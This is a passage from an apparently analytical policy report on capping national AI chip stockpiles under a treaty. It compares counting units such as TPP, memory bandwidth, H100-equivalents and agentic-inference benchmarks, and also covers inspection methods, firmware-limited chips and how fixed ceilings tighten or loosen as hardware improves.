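| AMD MI325X | 75,600 | 55,800 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 26,400 | 41,900 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 11,300 | 17,400 |

If a holder must stay within both limits, the smaller number in each row applies, so it can have up to 83,800 H20s or 11,300 Rubins. If it breaks the rule only by exceeding both limits, the larger number applies, so it can have up to 668,000 H20s or any number of Groq chips.

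Limiting both processing performance and memory bandwidth is safer than limiting only one. But a country that wanted only to slow its rival's training would gain little from restricting H20s as heavily as the bandwidth limit does, and the rival would ask for something in return. The second limit is worth negotiating if the country is also concerned about inference, which it usually should be given how much AI work agents now do.

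### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Bandwidth is only one of the specifications that determine how much work a chip completes. A unit based on delivered throughput would aim to count that work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The index is a model and doesn't require testing every chip. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch AI holds the workload fixed, estimates how much of it each type of system could handle, and states the result in GB300-equivalents.

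A GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on the agent workloads the index models, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. A cap equivalent to 10,000 GB300s would therefore allow 25,000 H100s if measured by 8-bit speed, and about 250,000 if measured by the index.

The largest gap on the datasheet, between the GB300's 4-bit speed and the H100's 8-bit speed, is 7.6-fold, well short of 25-fold. The memory left over after loading the model probably explains part of the difference. Eight H100s have 640 GB, so a 500 GB model leaves 140 GB for caching conversations. Eight chips with the GB300's memory would have 2,224 GB and leave 1,724 GB, about twelve times as much.

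Capacity per chip also depends on how many chips share a fast interconnect. GB300s in a rack of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in servers of eight, although the two products use the same silicon. Large models of this type send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, which sit on different chips, and the rack's fast links allow those parts to be spread across more chips. A ceiling based on this index therefore has to account for how chips are installed. An inspector who recorded only the type of silicon could misjudge capacity by a factor of almost two.

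### AgentPerf and InferenceX

Two public benchmarks measure the quantity that the index models. AgentPerf, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a real system to find how many agents it can run at once while meeting set targets for output speed and the wait before the first token. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 against 1.4 per H200, a ratio of about 41.

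That is a wider gap than the index shows, even though the H200 is a stronger chip than the H100. The choice of model may explain some of it. AgentPerf used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose parameters take about 800 GB at 4 bits. That leaves about 41 GB per chip for caches in a server of eight H200s, compared with 267 GB per chip in a GB300 rack.

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, which continuously tests hundreds of chips with popular open-source software. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays long agent sessions from programmers who agreed to share their use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. SemiAnalysis's *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the published versions of these sessions omit the text and code but keep the length and timing of each request and the amount of context it reuses.

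The table lists these results next to the datasheet ratings. The InferenceX and AgentX figures are the results as Nvidia reports them, and "up to" marks the most favorable case it reports.

| Measure | Compared with | Counted per | GB300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | H100 | Chip | 2.4 times |
| 8-bit speed | H100 | Chip | 2.5 times |
| Inference Performance Index | H100 | Chip | About 25 times |
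| AgentPerf, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | H200 | Chip | About 41 times |
| AgentPerf, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | H200 | Megawatt | About 24 times |
| AgentX, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | H200 | Megawatt | Up to 15 times |
| AgentX, Kimi K3 | H200 | Megawatt | Up to 80 times |
| InferenceX, February 2026 | Hopper chips | Megawatt | Up to 50 times |

Results per megawatt are useful to buyers who are short of electricity, but setting a cap on chips requires results per chip. On AgentPerf, the GB300's lead per chip is about 1.7 times its lead per megawatt. If the same ratio held for AgentX, a 15-fold lead per megawatt would be a roughly 26-fold lead per chip.

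IFP is much more skeptical about Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300. In December 2025 it examined Nvidia's claim that Blackwell chips deliver 30 times the H200's inference performance and found that the comparison combined the best case for Blackwell with the worst for the H200. Nvidia had assumed 4-bit models on Blackwell and 8-bit models on the H200, and a workload that favored large interconnect groups. IFP estimated that, for the same money, Blackwell was nearly equal to the H200 on many workloads and up to 5 times better on those that suited it best.

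Part of the disagreement comes from dividing by price, which makes sense for a buyer but not for someone counting chips. The rest seems to come from differences in workload. Large racks do best when running agents that use huge models with long contexts, which is what all the 2026 agent benchmarks test. Their advantage would be much smaller in a stockpile used mostly to answer short questions with small models.

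### How far the ratings move

The obvious objection to delivered throughput is that it isn't a property of the chip. The table shows that it also depends on the model being run. NVIDIA reports that the GB300's advantage on AgentX is up to 15 times on one model and up to 80 times on another. At 4 bits, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 would take 1,400 GB, more than the 1,128 GB in a server of eight H200s. The H200s would then have to spread the model over two servers joined by slower links, which probably explains much of the gap.

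Response speed can affect throughput even more. MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons published in November 2026, tests each system at many levels of load. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Rubin system handling 1,536 requests at once generated about 48,900 tokens per second in total, or 32 for each user. With five requests, the same class of system generated about 800 in total, or 161 for each user. Total output was therefore 98% lower when each user received tokens five times as fast.

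The choice of speed also changes how chips compare. NVIDIA claims that at 160 tokens per second per user, a Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt as a GB300 rack, although Rubin has only 2.4 times the bandwidth. The GB300 rack is presumably close to its maximum speed at that point and can serve very few users at once. A party that owned mostly GB300s would want the official test run at that speed, because its chips would then count for very little compared with Rubins.

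Software can also raise throughput on the same hardware. The Decoder reports that it improved Nvidia's MLPerf results 2.7-fold. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) reports a larger gain from guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in a single pass. On GB300s writing 150 tokens per second for each user, this cut the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11. Epoch AI expects guessing ahead to raise throughput only 1.6 to 2 times at more ordinary speeds.

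SemiAnalysis runs its tests every night because, it says, results from a fixed date "quickly go stale". The tests also make results change faster. In its first months, AgentX prompted more than 50 improvements to widely used inference software.

Some throughput gains come from storage rather than from the chips or their software. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested one server of eight B300s on real coding sessions for eight hours at a time. According to Nexithon Technologies, keeping old caches on shared solid-state drives raised the server's output per chip 3.7 times, because it no longer had to reprocess earlier context. An inspector who counted only chips would miss this gain, while a holder subject to a ceiling on measured output could exceed it by buying drives.

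Stating results as ratios removes some of this instability. If new software made every chip twice as fast, a GB300 would still be worth 25 H100s. But programmers put most of their effort into the newest chips, so the ratio will probably rise for a while after each launch.

*TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark built by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, EPCC and Imperial College London, makes a related case against any single number. It compares cost, speed and accuracy across different chips without naming a best chip overall. This helps buyers choose the chip that suits their work, but a treaty needs a rule for deciding whether a holder is over the limit, and the comparison doesn't provide one.

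Measured ratings would also be open to manipulation. If inspectors tested the holder's own systems, the holder could install poor software before the visit to lower the score. Chipmakers could also have a reason to prefer low scores. Artificial Analysis developed AgentPerf with Nvidia, according to Forkast. Nvidia now wants its chips to score as high as possible, but under a ceiling, a chipmaker could sell more chips if they scored low.

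It would be safer to test each type of system once, on neutral premises, and put the result in a fixed table of ratings. The parties would have to agree on the models, the length and reuse of the context, the minimum speed for each user and the date of the software. To keep a maker from holding back its best software, they could let anyone submit a faster setup and base the rating on the best result. The performance a holder got from its own systems would then be irrelevant, and an inspector would need to know only how many of each type it had.

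These ratings would still be rough, perhaps wrong by a factor of three for some workloads. They would probably be better than bandwidth for a limit on AI agents, since bandwidth rates a GB300 at 2.4 H100s, while the index rates it at 25 and AgentPerf gives it an even larger lead over the H200. The case for them is weaker for a limit on inference in general, where a drafter could reasonably prefer a bandwidth limit combined with a TPP limit, which both sides can check against a datasheet.

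## Adding up and checking a mixed stockpile

Large holders usually own several generations of chips, bought as each was released. To check the whole stockpile against a cap, someone has to add up different kinds of chips and confirm that the list matches what is in the buildings.

### The sum

The procedure is the same in every unit. List the chips by model, fix one rating for each model, multiply each rating by the number of chips, and add up the results:

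Total = n<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + … + n<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>

Here n<sub>1</sub> is the number of chips of the first model, r<sub>1</sub> is that model's rating in the chosen unit, and k is the number of models. In a chip count, every rating is 1. The holder complies if the total is no higher than the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* applies the same sum to AI chips worldwide and gets more than 15 million H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit speed.

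The arithmetic is easy, so most mistakes will come from the list. "Model" has to mean the exact product. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists Nvidia's B300 at about 4,500 TFLOP/s, while the reference table gives 5,000 for the GB300 at 8 bits, although the two use the same silicon. Listing 40,000 GB300s as B300s would lower the total by about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The list also has to cover every company under common control, or a holder could divide its chips among subsidiaries. BIS dealt with a similar problem in its November 2026 remote-access rule by looking at where a customer's "ultimate parent company" has its headquarters.

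### Two holders compared

Suppose Holder A has 100,000 H100s and 50,000 H20s, while Holder B has 40,000 GB300s and 20,000 A100s with 80 GB of memory each. The table applies the ratings from the reference table to both stockpiles.

| Unit | 100,000 H100s | 50,000 H20s | Holder A | 40,000 GB300s | 20,000 A100s | Holder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (packages) | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
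| Compute dies | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 16-bit speed (million TFLOP/s) | 98.9 | 7.4 | 106.3 | 100.0 | 6.2 | 106.2 |
| H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed | 100,000 | 7,500 | 107,500 | 101,100 | 6,300 | 107,400 |
| TPP (billions) | 1.58 | 0.12 | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| Memory (million GB) | 8.0 | 4.8 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 12.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 335,000 | 200,000 | 535,000 | 320,000 | 40,000 | 360,000 |
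| Modelled agentic inference (H100 = 1) | 100,000 | No rating | Over 100,000 | 1,000,000 | No rating | Over 1,000,000 |

Holder A has two and a half times as many chips, but a GB300 does about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the holders nearly tie in H100-equivalents. A leads by about 110 H100-equivalents, or 0.1%. Even this small lead depends on how the rule rates the A100, which has no 8-bit floating-point mode. The table uses the A100's 8-bit integer speed, as Epoch AI would. If the rule allowed only floating-point speeds and rated the A100 by its 16-bit speed, B's total would drop to about 104,200 H100-equivalents.

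B's lead in TPP comes entirely from the GB300's fast 4-bit mode. If B owned GB200s instead, its TPP would be 1.70 billion, the same as A's. So B has more computing power than A only if it can use 4-bit arithmetic.

A has almost 50% more memory bandwidth than B, mainly because of its H20s. The H100s and the GB300s have similar total bandwidth, but the H20s add five times as much as B's A100s. The H20s provide 37% of A's bandwidth but only 7% of its arithmetic.

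On modelled agentic inference, B is far ahead because a GB300 counts as about 25 H100s on the index. The table has no index rating for the H20 or the A100, but including them would be very unlikely to change the order. To match B's GB300s alone, A would need each H20 to be worth 18 H100s, and in the Llama example an H20 was worth at most 1.35 H100s.

B leads in inference even though the two holders have almost the same amount of memory. Wccftech's *Nvidias Blackwell Ultra Pushes Agentic AI Performance to New Heights* credits the 4-bit format and the larger interconnect group, which has 72 chips instead of 8. Each group normally keeps its own copy of the model, so larger groups mean fewer copies and more free memory. If both holders ran the 500 GB Kimi K2.6 on all their chips, A would have 3.4 million GB left for caching conversations and B would have 11.2 million.

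Only B would therefore exceed a ceiling of 2 billion TPP, and only A would exceed a ceiling of 400,000 TB/s. Each holder could also make its stockpile look like the smaller one by choosing which accurate total to quote.

### Where the sum misleads

As the Kimi example shows, a total leaves out how the owner has connected the chips, which can affect how much they produce. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares B300s in ordinary servers with GB300s in racks of 72, on replayed coding sessions. At the lowest of three speeds per user, a million tokens cost $0.037 on the B300s and $0.009 on the GB300s. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning either chip costs about the same per hour ($2.26 and $2.31), so the GB300s must have produced about four times as many tokens per chip. At the highest speed, the B300s produced about 45% more per chip.

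Chips in a large interconnect group can outperform better chips in a smaller one. The GB200 has less memory than the B300 and a slower 4-bit mode, but in another comparison SemiAnalysis found that GB200s in racks produced 8% to 42% more tokens per chip than B300s in servers. Epoch AI assumed that all the world's GB200s and GB300s were in racks of 72 when it estimated what they could do, but an inspector would have to check whether they were. The simplest remedy is to list the rack and server versions as separate models, each with its own inference rating.

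Mixing chips in one training run can also slow the faster ones, because in an ordinary large run every chip processes its share of the data and then waits for the others. If Holder A gave all its chips equal shares, the H100s would spend most of their time waiting for the H20s, and the 150,000 chips together would do less than a quarter of what the H100s could do alone. A sensible operator would give the H20s smaller shares or leave them out. Even if the work were divided perfectly, the H20s would add only 7.5% to the H100s' output.

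For inference, a mixed stockpile can do more than the sum of its parts. In the earlier Llama example, when every prompt is new, a pair of H100s writes 1,350 tokens per second and a pair of H20s only 470. But the H100s' arithmetic units are idle for more than half the time while they wait for memory. They could use that time to process the H20s' prompts and send over the results, and the H20s could then write 1,810 tokens per second. Across Holder A's whole stockpile, output would rise from about 79 million to 113 million tokens per second, or by 42%. (These figures assume full rated speeds and fast enough links, so the real gain would probably be smaller.)

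Operators have begun to buy hardware for this purpose. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* describes Groq's newer chips as "co-processors" that generate answers alongside GPUs, and concludes that an evaluator should compare pairs of specialized pools, including the connection between them, instead of single chips. This complicates any unit based on delivered throughput, because the throughput a chip adds depends on what other hardware the holder owns.

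Some chips have no fast connection to the rest of the stockpile. The remote-access rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, adds up TPP across data centers only if they are linked. Under such a limit, Holder A could in principle split its stock among 142 unlinked sites and keep each within 12,000,000 TPP. A holdings ceiling should probably count unlinked chips in full, because a holder can add a network connection much faster than it can buy 100,000 chips.

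As with a chip count, failed chips should stay in the total until an inspector has seen them destroyed. Epoch AI counts chips once they are ready for installation and makes no explicit deduction for retirements. It reasons that recent sales are so large that old chips barely affect the world total. That may not be true of a single holder that bought early. Scrapping its A100s would cut B's chip count by a third, its bandwidth by 11% and its TPP by only 4%.

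Owners could install crated chips within months, so a discount for storage would reward building up a reserve. An exemption is easier to justify when outsiders can verify that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors continuously verify that powered-off hardware isn't operating. Age alone shouldn't reduce a chip's rating, because an old A100 may break down more often than a new one but can do the same arithmetic while it works.

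### One score or several ceilings

A drafter who cares about both arithmetic and bandwidth can combine them into one score or set a ceiling on each. To get a score, the drafter converts both totals into H100s, dividing TPP by 15,832 and bandwidth by 3.35 TB/s, and takes a weighted average. Holder A has the TPP of 107,500 H100s and the bandwidth of 159,700. Holder B has the TPP of 157,900 and the bandwidth of 107,500.

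| Weight on TPP | Weight on bandwidth | Holder A's score | Holder B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 128,400 | 137,700 |
| 50% | 50% | 133,600 | 132,700 |
| 40% | 60% | 138,800 | 127,600 |

With a ceiling of 135,000, both holders would comply if the weights were equal. Moving ten percentage points from one weight to the other would put one holder over the ceiling, and which one depends on the direction of the change. No fact about the chips determines which weights are right, so the parties would be bargaining over who has to reduce their stockpile.

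A score also lets a holder offset an excess in one measure with a shortfall in the other. With equal weights, a country that bought only H20s could own about 200,000 within the ceiling of 135,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips would have as much bandwidth as 240,000 H100s, so a ceiling meant to limit inference would fail.

Two separate ceilings would prevent this. Suppose a holder's total TPP and total bandwidth were each capped at the level of 135,000 H100s. A would exceed the bandwidth limit and could comply by giving up about 20,700 H20s, which would reduce its TPP by only 3%. B would exceed the TPP limit and would have to give up about 6,000 GB300s. Each would lose some of what it had most of, which is presumably what the drafter wanted.

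Separate ceilings have drawbacks too. The parties have to agree on a level for each ceiling and inspect for it, and a holder with an unusual mix may reach one limit while still far below the other. A score is more convenient if holders are to trade allowances, since they need a common unit. Adding delivered inference to a score would be harder still, because the parties would have to agree on how to test it before they could negotiate its weight.

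Two ceilings, one on TPP and one on bandwidth, seem the better default. A third ceiling, on memory, would take little extra work because the inspector would already know the model of every chip.

### What an inspector has to confirm

| Unit | What the inspector needs to know | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | How many packages there are, with none counted twice | Serial numbers, site visits, cameras |
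| Arithmetic speed, TPP, H100-equivalents | The above, plus the exact model | Markings and a speed test in each number format |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | The same | Markings and a test that fills and reads the memory |
| Agentic inference | The above, plus how the holder has connected the chips | Inspection of racks and links, an agreed benchmark |

Serial numbers stop a holder from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites, or from swapping a declared chip for a stronger one between visits. They work best when the maker supplies its own list of the chips it shipped. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that could prove their location remotely. Each chip would use a private key to answer servers around the world, and the servers would time its replies. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. The method also needs new chips or a second processor beside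 each old one, so at first it would be of little use for checking a stockpile like Holder A's.

A label isn't enough to identify the model, since an H20 contains the same large die as an H100. The inspector should choose a test that separates the models a holder might confuse or disguise. Almost any arithmetic test will distinguish an H100 from an H20, because the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. An H100 and an H200 have the same arithmetic speed, so only a test of memory capacity or bandwidth can distinguish them. The inspector has to test 4-bit speed or memory to distinguish a GB200 from a GB300.

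An inspector can test a random sample instead of all 150,000 chips. If 5% of Holder A's "H20s" were actually H100s, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% were, the same chance would require a sample of about 300. The inspector must choose the sample, because a holder hiding H100s would offer only real H20s. In its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security lets the testing laboratory choose. The bureau also bars the laboratory from having a financial stake in any party to the sale, and can withdraw its approval of the laboratory at any time. It accepts only laboratories headquartered in the United States. Another party to a treaty would be unlikely to agree to that, so a treaty would need joint teams or a neutral laboratory.

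A speed test shows that a chip can run at least as fast as the result, but not that it can't run faster. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) measured Nvidia and AMD chips at a range of power limits, which an operator can set. An H100 generated 2,191 tokens per second at its full 700 W and only 780 at the lowest limit. An H200 was faster than the H100 at full power but slower at the lowest limit. A holder could therefore turn down the power before an inspection to make a chip look much weaker than it is, or to make the stronger of two models look like the weaker one. Inspectors should control the power limit and clock speed themselves and run their own software.

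Electricity use is a useful cross-check but a poor measure of computing power. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the H100 a power rating of 700 W. The commonly cited ratings are 400 W for an H20 or an A100 and 1,400 W for a GB300. At those ratings, A's chips would draw up to 90 MW and B's up to 64 MW, even though both total the same number of H100-equivalents.

Most meters measure a whole building, which adds to the uncertainty. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) finds that GPUs typically account for more than 70% of a rack's power. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the total rating of its chips, or 1.4 kW for each H100, while Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW. A reading of 140 MW could therefore mean 100,000 H100s by Epoch AI's figure or 140,000 by Koopmanschap and Barten's. An inspector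 who had already visited the site could make a more accurate estimate, because the servers and cooling equipment also have power ratings.

An inspector can learn more from a power reading that is too high than from one that is too low. If a site draws more power than all its declared equipment could use, some equipment is missing from the list. A low reading may mean only that the chips are idle or that the operator has lowered their power limit, which reduces speed only slightly. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, a GB200 limited to 960 W, 80% of its full power, gave 2.4 times the performance of an H100, compared with 2.5 times at full power. The cluster's operators preferred the lower setting because it let them fit more chips into the same power budget.

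These checks cover only declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most undeclared sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, mainly by spotting cooling equipment in satellite images. A site with 100 would fit in a 12-meter shipping container. They don't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Since inspectors could miss a hidden site with 10,000, which would add 9% to either holder's total, it makes little sense to argue over whether A or B leads by 0.1%.

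### Chips limited by firmware

*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) describes the A800, H800 and H20 as "detuned" versions of other Nvidia chips. Detuning should lower a chip's rating only if it is permanent, because an update could undo a limit set in firmware, the software built into the chip.

Suppose that only firmware limited Holder A's H20s, and that an update could give them the full speed of an H100. A's total would rise from 107,500 to 150,000 H100-equivalents, and its TPP from 1.7 billion to almost 2.4 billion. A speed test run before the update would not have revealed this extra capacity.

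To show that a limit is permanent, a maker could provide design documents or let inspectors take apart and destroy a few chips. The January 2026 rule requires the laboratory to confirm that a chip's figures are "at or below the specifications" in the application. To confirm this convincingly, the laboratory would have to look for hidden capacity as well as run a benchmark.

If the cap ignores firmware limits, countries can't use them to comply. That may be a drawback, because two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include restrictions on a chip's speed or number format among their enforcement tools. A country has little reason to accept such restrictions if restricted chips count the same as unrestricted ones. The drafter could set two ceilings here too, one on the speed that the firmware currently allows and a higher one on the speed the chips could reach without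 it. A holder that unlocked its chips could then exceed the lower ceiling by no more than the gap between the two.

The size of that gap should depend on who can unlock the chips. Makers usually protect firmware with a cryptographic key, so that a chip accepts only updates the maker has signed. A country whose own companies hold the key could order them to unlock its restricted chips in a crisis, so those chips should get little or no discount. A country that bought its chips from a rival would have to steal the key or defeat the protection. That is harder, but a government that could unlock a few hundred thousand chips this way would have good reason to try.

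Small updates also matter when a holder has many chips. An update that made Holder B's 40,000 GB300s 1% faster would add 24 million TPP, twice the threshold for the remote-access rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. A holdings ceiling should require the same of holders and chipmakers, and should apply the higher rating to every chip that can take the update.

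## Whether a fixed ceiling tightens or loosens as hardware improves

Suppose a treaty sets a fixed cap on a country's total processing performance (TPP), equal to that of 100,000 H100s, and the country then replaces its H100s with GB300s. Measured by chip count, the ceiling becomes much tighter, because the country may own only about 26,000 of the new chips. But measured by how many AI agents the country can run, it becomes much looser, because those 26,000 chips can run more than six times as many as the H100s they replaced.

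### Four meanings of "tighter"

A ceiling can become tighter in at least four ways:

- The holder may own fewer chips.
- The holder can do less of the work that the drafter wanted to limit.
- The ceiling becomes a smaller share of what the holder would otherwise own.
- The holder has to spend more to reach the ceiling.

Most drafters care about capability, or how much work the holder can do. The number of chips matters mainly to chipmakers, who sell fewer of them, and to inspectors, who have fewer to count. The share of the chips a company could afford that it is allowed to hold affects whether the rule lasts, since a company that could afford fifty times its ceiling has far more reason to cheat or lobby for repeal than one that could afford twice as much as its ceiling.

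Falling chip prices make a fixed ceiling feel looser to a poor country, because it can fill its allowance for less money. But more companies can then afford to reach the ceiling, so the rule starts to restrict holders it did not affect before.

### The three factors behind capability

The capability that a ceiling allows is the product of three factors:

Capability allowed = ceiling × delivered work per rated unit × software efficiency

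The ceiling is the number in the treaty. Delivered work per rated unit is how much of a task the hardware completes for each unit counted against the ceiling, whether a chip, a point of TPP, an H100-equivalent or a TB/s of bandwidth. Software efficiency is how much the holder gets out of that work. For example, a training method that produces an equally good model with half the arithmetic doubles software efficiency.

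A fixed ceiling loosens for a given use if a new chip's advantage at that use is greater than its advantage in the capped unit, and tightens if it is smaller. On Epoch AI's index, a GB300 does about 25 times as much agentic inference as an H100 but has 3.8 times the TPP. A fixed TPP ceiling therefore allows about 6.6 times (25 ÷ 3.8) as much agentic inference with GB300s as with H100s.

The line between delivered work and software efficiency is partly a matter of convention. A GB300 reaches 25 times an H100's output only with software that exploits its memory and links, so an analyst who adds a separate gain for that software counts the same gain twice. One solution is to rate all chips with the software available on a fixed date and treat every later improvement as software efficiency.

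### Replacing 100,000 H100s with GB300s

The table shows what happens if a holder at its ceiling replaces 100,000 H100s with as many GB300s as the rule allows. The three middle columns show how many H100s would match the new chips on each kind of performance, so a figure above 100,000 means the ceiling has loosened.

| Ceiling set in | GB300s allowed | 8-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Agentic inference | Cost of the chips |
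|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 253,000 | 239,000 | 2,500,000 | $4.2 billion |
| H100-equivalents (8-bit) | 40,000 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 1,000,000 | $1.7 billion |
| TPP | 26,400 | 67,000 | 63,000 | 660,000 | $1.1 billion |
| Memory bandwidth | 41,900 | 106,000 | 100,000 | 1,050,000 | $1.8 billion |

A fixed ceiling on chip count loosens for every use as hardware improves, because a GB300 is better than an H100 at everything in the table. Under the other three units, whether the ceiling tightens or loosens depends on the workload. For example, replacing H100s with GB300s under a ceiling on 8-bit processing performance doesn't change how much 8-bit training is possible, by definition, but it allows ten times as much agentic inference.

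The TPP ceiling is the only one of the four that clearly tightens for 8-bit training, because the GB300's 4-bit speed counts toward the cap. Under the same ceiling, a developer who learned to train in 4 bits would have the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running at their 8-bit speed.

The bandwidth column is a rough guide to inference with small models that fit easily on either chip. The TPP ceiling tightens by more than a third for a company that answers short questions with such models, but loosens more than sixfold for a company that runs agents on very large models.

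The 25-fold figure is uncertain, but the TPP ceiling would loosen even if the GB300's advantage were much smaller. If it were only a third as large on some agent workload, about 8 times, the ceiling would still allow 220,000 H100s' worth. It would tighten only for work on which a GB300 performs less than 3.8 times as well as an H100.

A holder could own about 11,300 Rubins under either the TPP or the 8-bit ceiling. Those chips would have the 16-bit speed of 46,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 65,000. So although an 8-bit ceiling left 16-bit training capacity unchanged when the GB300 replaced the H100, it would cut that capacity by more than half when Rubin replaced the H100. Under a bandwidth ceiling, the holder could own 17,400 Rubins and would gain about 54% in 8-bit arithmetic.

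The cost column uses prices from Epoch AI, which puts an H100 at $26,000 in 2025 and implies about $42,000 for a GB300. The original 100,000 H100s would have cost $2.6 billion. Filling a chip count with the best hardware now costs 60% more than it did with H100s, while filling a TPP ceiling costs less than half as much. These costs exclude servers, networking and buildings.

### How fast the hardware is changing

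A single hardware swap shows the direction of change but not its speed. The best evidence on speed is a set of estimates by Epoch AI, which mostly combine chip sales with chip specifications.

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World computing capacity | 3.3 times | Since 2022 |
| World computing capacity | 3 times | 2025 |
| World 8-bit computing capacity | 2.6 times | One year, published November 2026 |
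| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| World memory bandwidth | 4.1 times | Trend published May 2026 |
| World agentic inference capacity | 4.6 times | One year, published November 2026 |
| TPP per dollar | 1.49 times | Early 2023 to late 2025 |

The 3.3-fold figure covers the chips of all the major designers. The figure for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the figure for quarterly sales comes from Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too, because recent chips make up most of it. Growth in total capacity seems to have slowed toward that rate, though the periods compared overlap.

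#### Inference per unit of arithmetic

Li found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold within a year while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, a ratio of 1.77. A holder that kept its 8-bit total fixed, but whose mix of chips changed as the world's did, would therefore have gained 77% in capacity to run agents. That is far less than the tenfold gain from replacing every H100 with a GB300, because most holders already owned some newer chips and few replace everything at once.

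An earlier estimate, by contrast, implies that an arithmetic ceiling wouldn't loosen for inference at all. In May 2026, Epoch AI projected that the output of the world's Blackwell chips running one fixed AI model would grow 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as arithmetic. But that estimate used general trends in arithmetic and bandwidth, and it assumed that every chip was in a rack of 72. Li's index also accounts for the extra memory and larger interconnect groups of newer systems, so it is probably the better guide to what the past year's hardware changed.

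Bandwidth's faster growth over the past few years may also not last. Rubin improves on the H100 more in 8-bit speed than in bandwidth. As Rubin chips spread, a fixed bandwidth ceiling could start to allow more arithmetic, after some years of allowing less.

#### The share of what the holder would otherwise own

Suppose a ceiling equals a company's holdings on the day it takes effect. The table shows, for three growth rates, the most the company could own later as a share of what it would have owned without the ceiling.

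| Growth without the ceiling | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3.3 times a year | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 4 times a year | 25% | 6% | 2% |

Epoch AI estimates roughly fourfold growth for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, and thinks Anthropic is probably growing faster. In this sense, a fixed ceiling on computing performance tightens very quickly, even while the capability it allows is rising.

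A generous ceiling can quickly become a small one. In the second quarter of 2022, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about 226,000 A100s, or 71,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. A ceiling at that level would have let one holder buy Nvidia's entire A100 output for the quarter, at a cost of $2.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold eleven times that much computing power in H100s and H200s alone. By late 2025, a buyer could have reached the same ceiling with 28,000 GB300s for about $1.2 billion.

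A fixed ceiling on chip count, by contrast, allows more computing power as chips improve. Nvidia sold about 1.2 million H100s, H200s, H20s and GB200s in the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI's figures for spending and prices imply that it sold about as many H100s, H200s, GB200s and GB300s in the last quarter of 2025. Between those quarters, the combined 8-bit speed of the chips sold rose about 2.4-fold and their combined TPP about threefold, nearly all because the chips were stronger. A holder that replaced old chips with the same number of new ones could have shared in that growth without moving closer to a ceiling on the count.

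For inference, drafters might prefer to compare the ceiling with demand. Epoch AI finds that use of AI output has been growing about tenfold a year, although it relies on imperfect proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes. A ceiling that allowed 77% more agent work each year would loosen in absolute terms but meet a rapidly shrinking share of demand.

#### The cost of reaching the ceiling

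Epoch AI estimates that the average inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more TPP each year between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the cost of filling a TPP ceiling falls by a third every year. The ceiling of 100,000 H100s would have cost about $1.1 billion to fill at the average price-performance of late 2025, and would cost around $340 million three years later.

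The cost of filling a fixed ceiling falls in steps. Price-performance hardly improved from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Price-performance also varies a lot between buyers. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the average TPP per dollar, so Google could have filled the same ceiling for about $440 million. This is partly because Google pays its suppliers' prices without Nvidia's margin on top.

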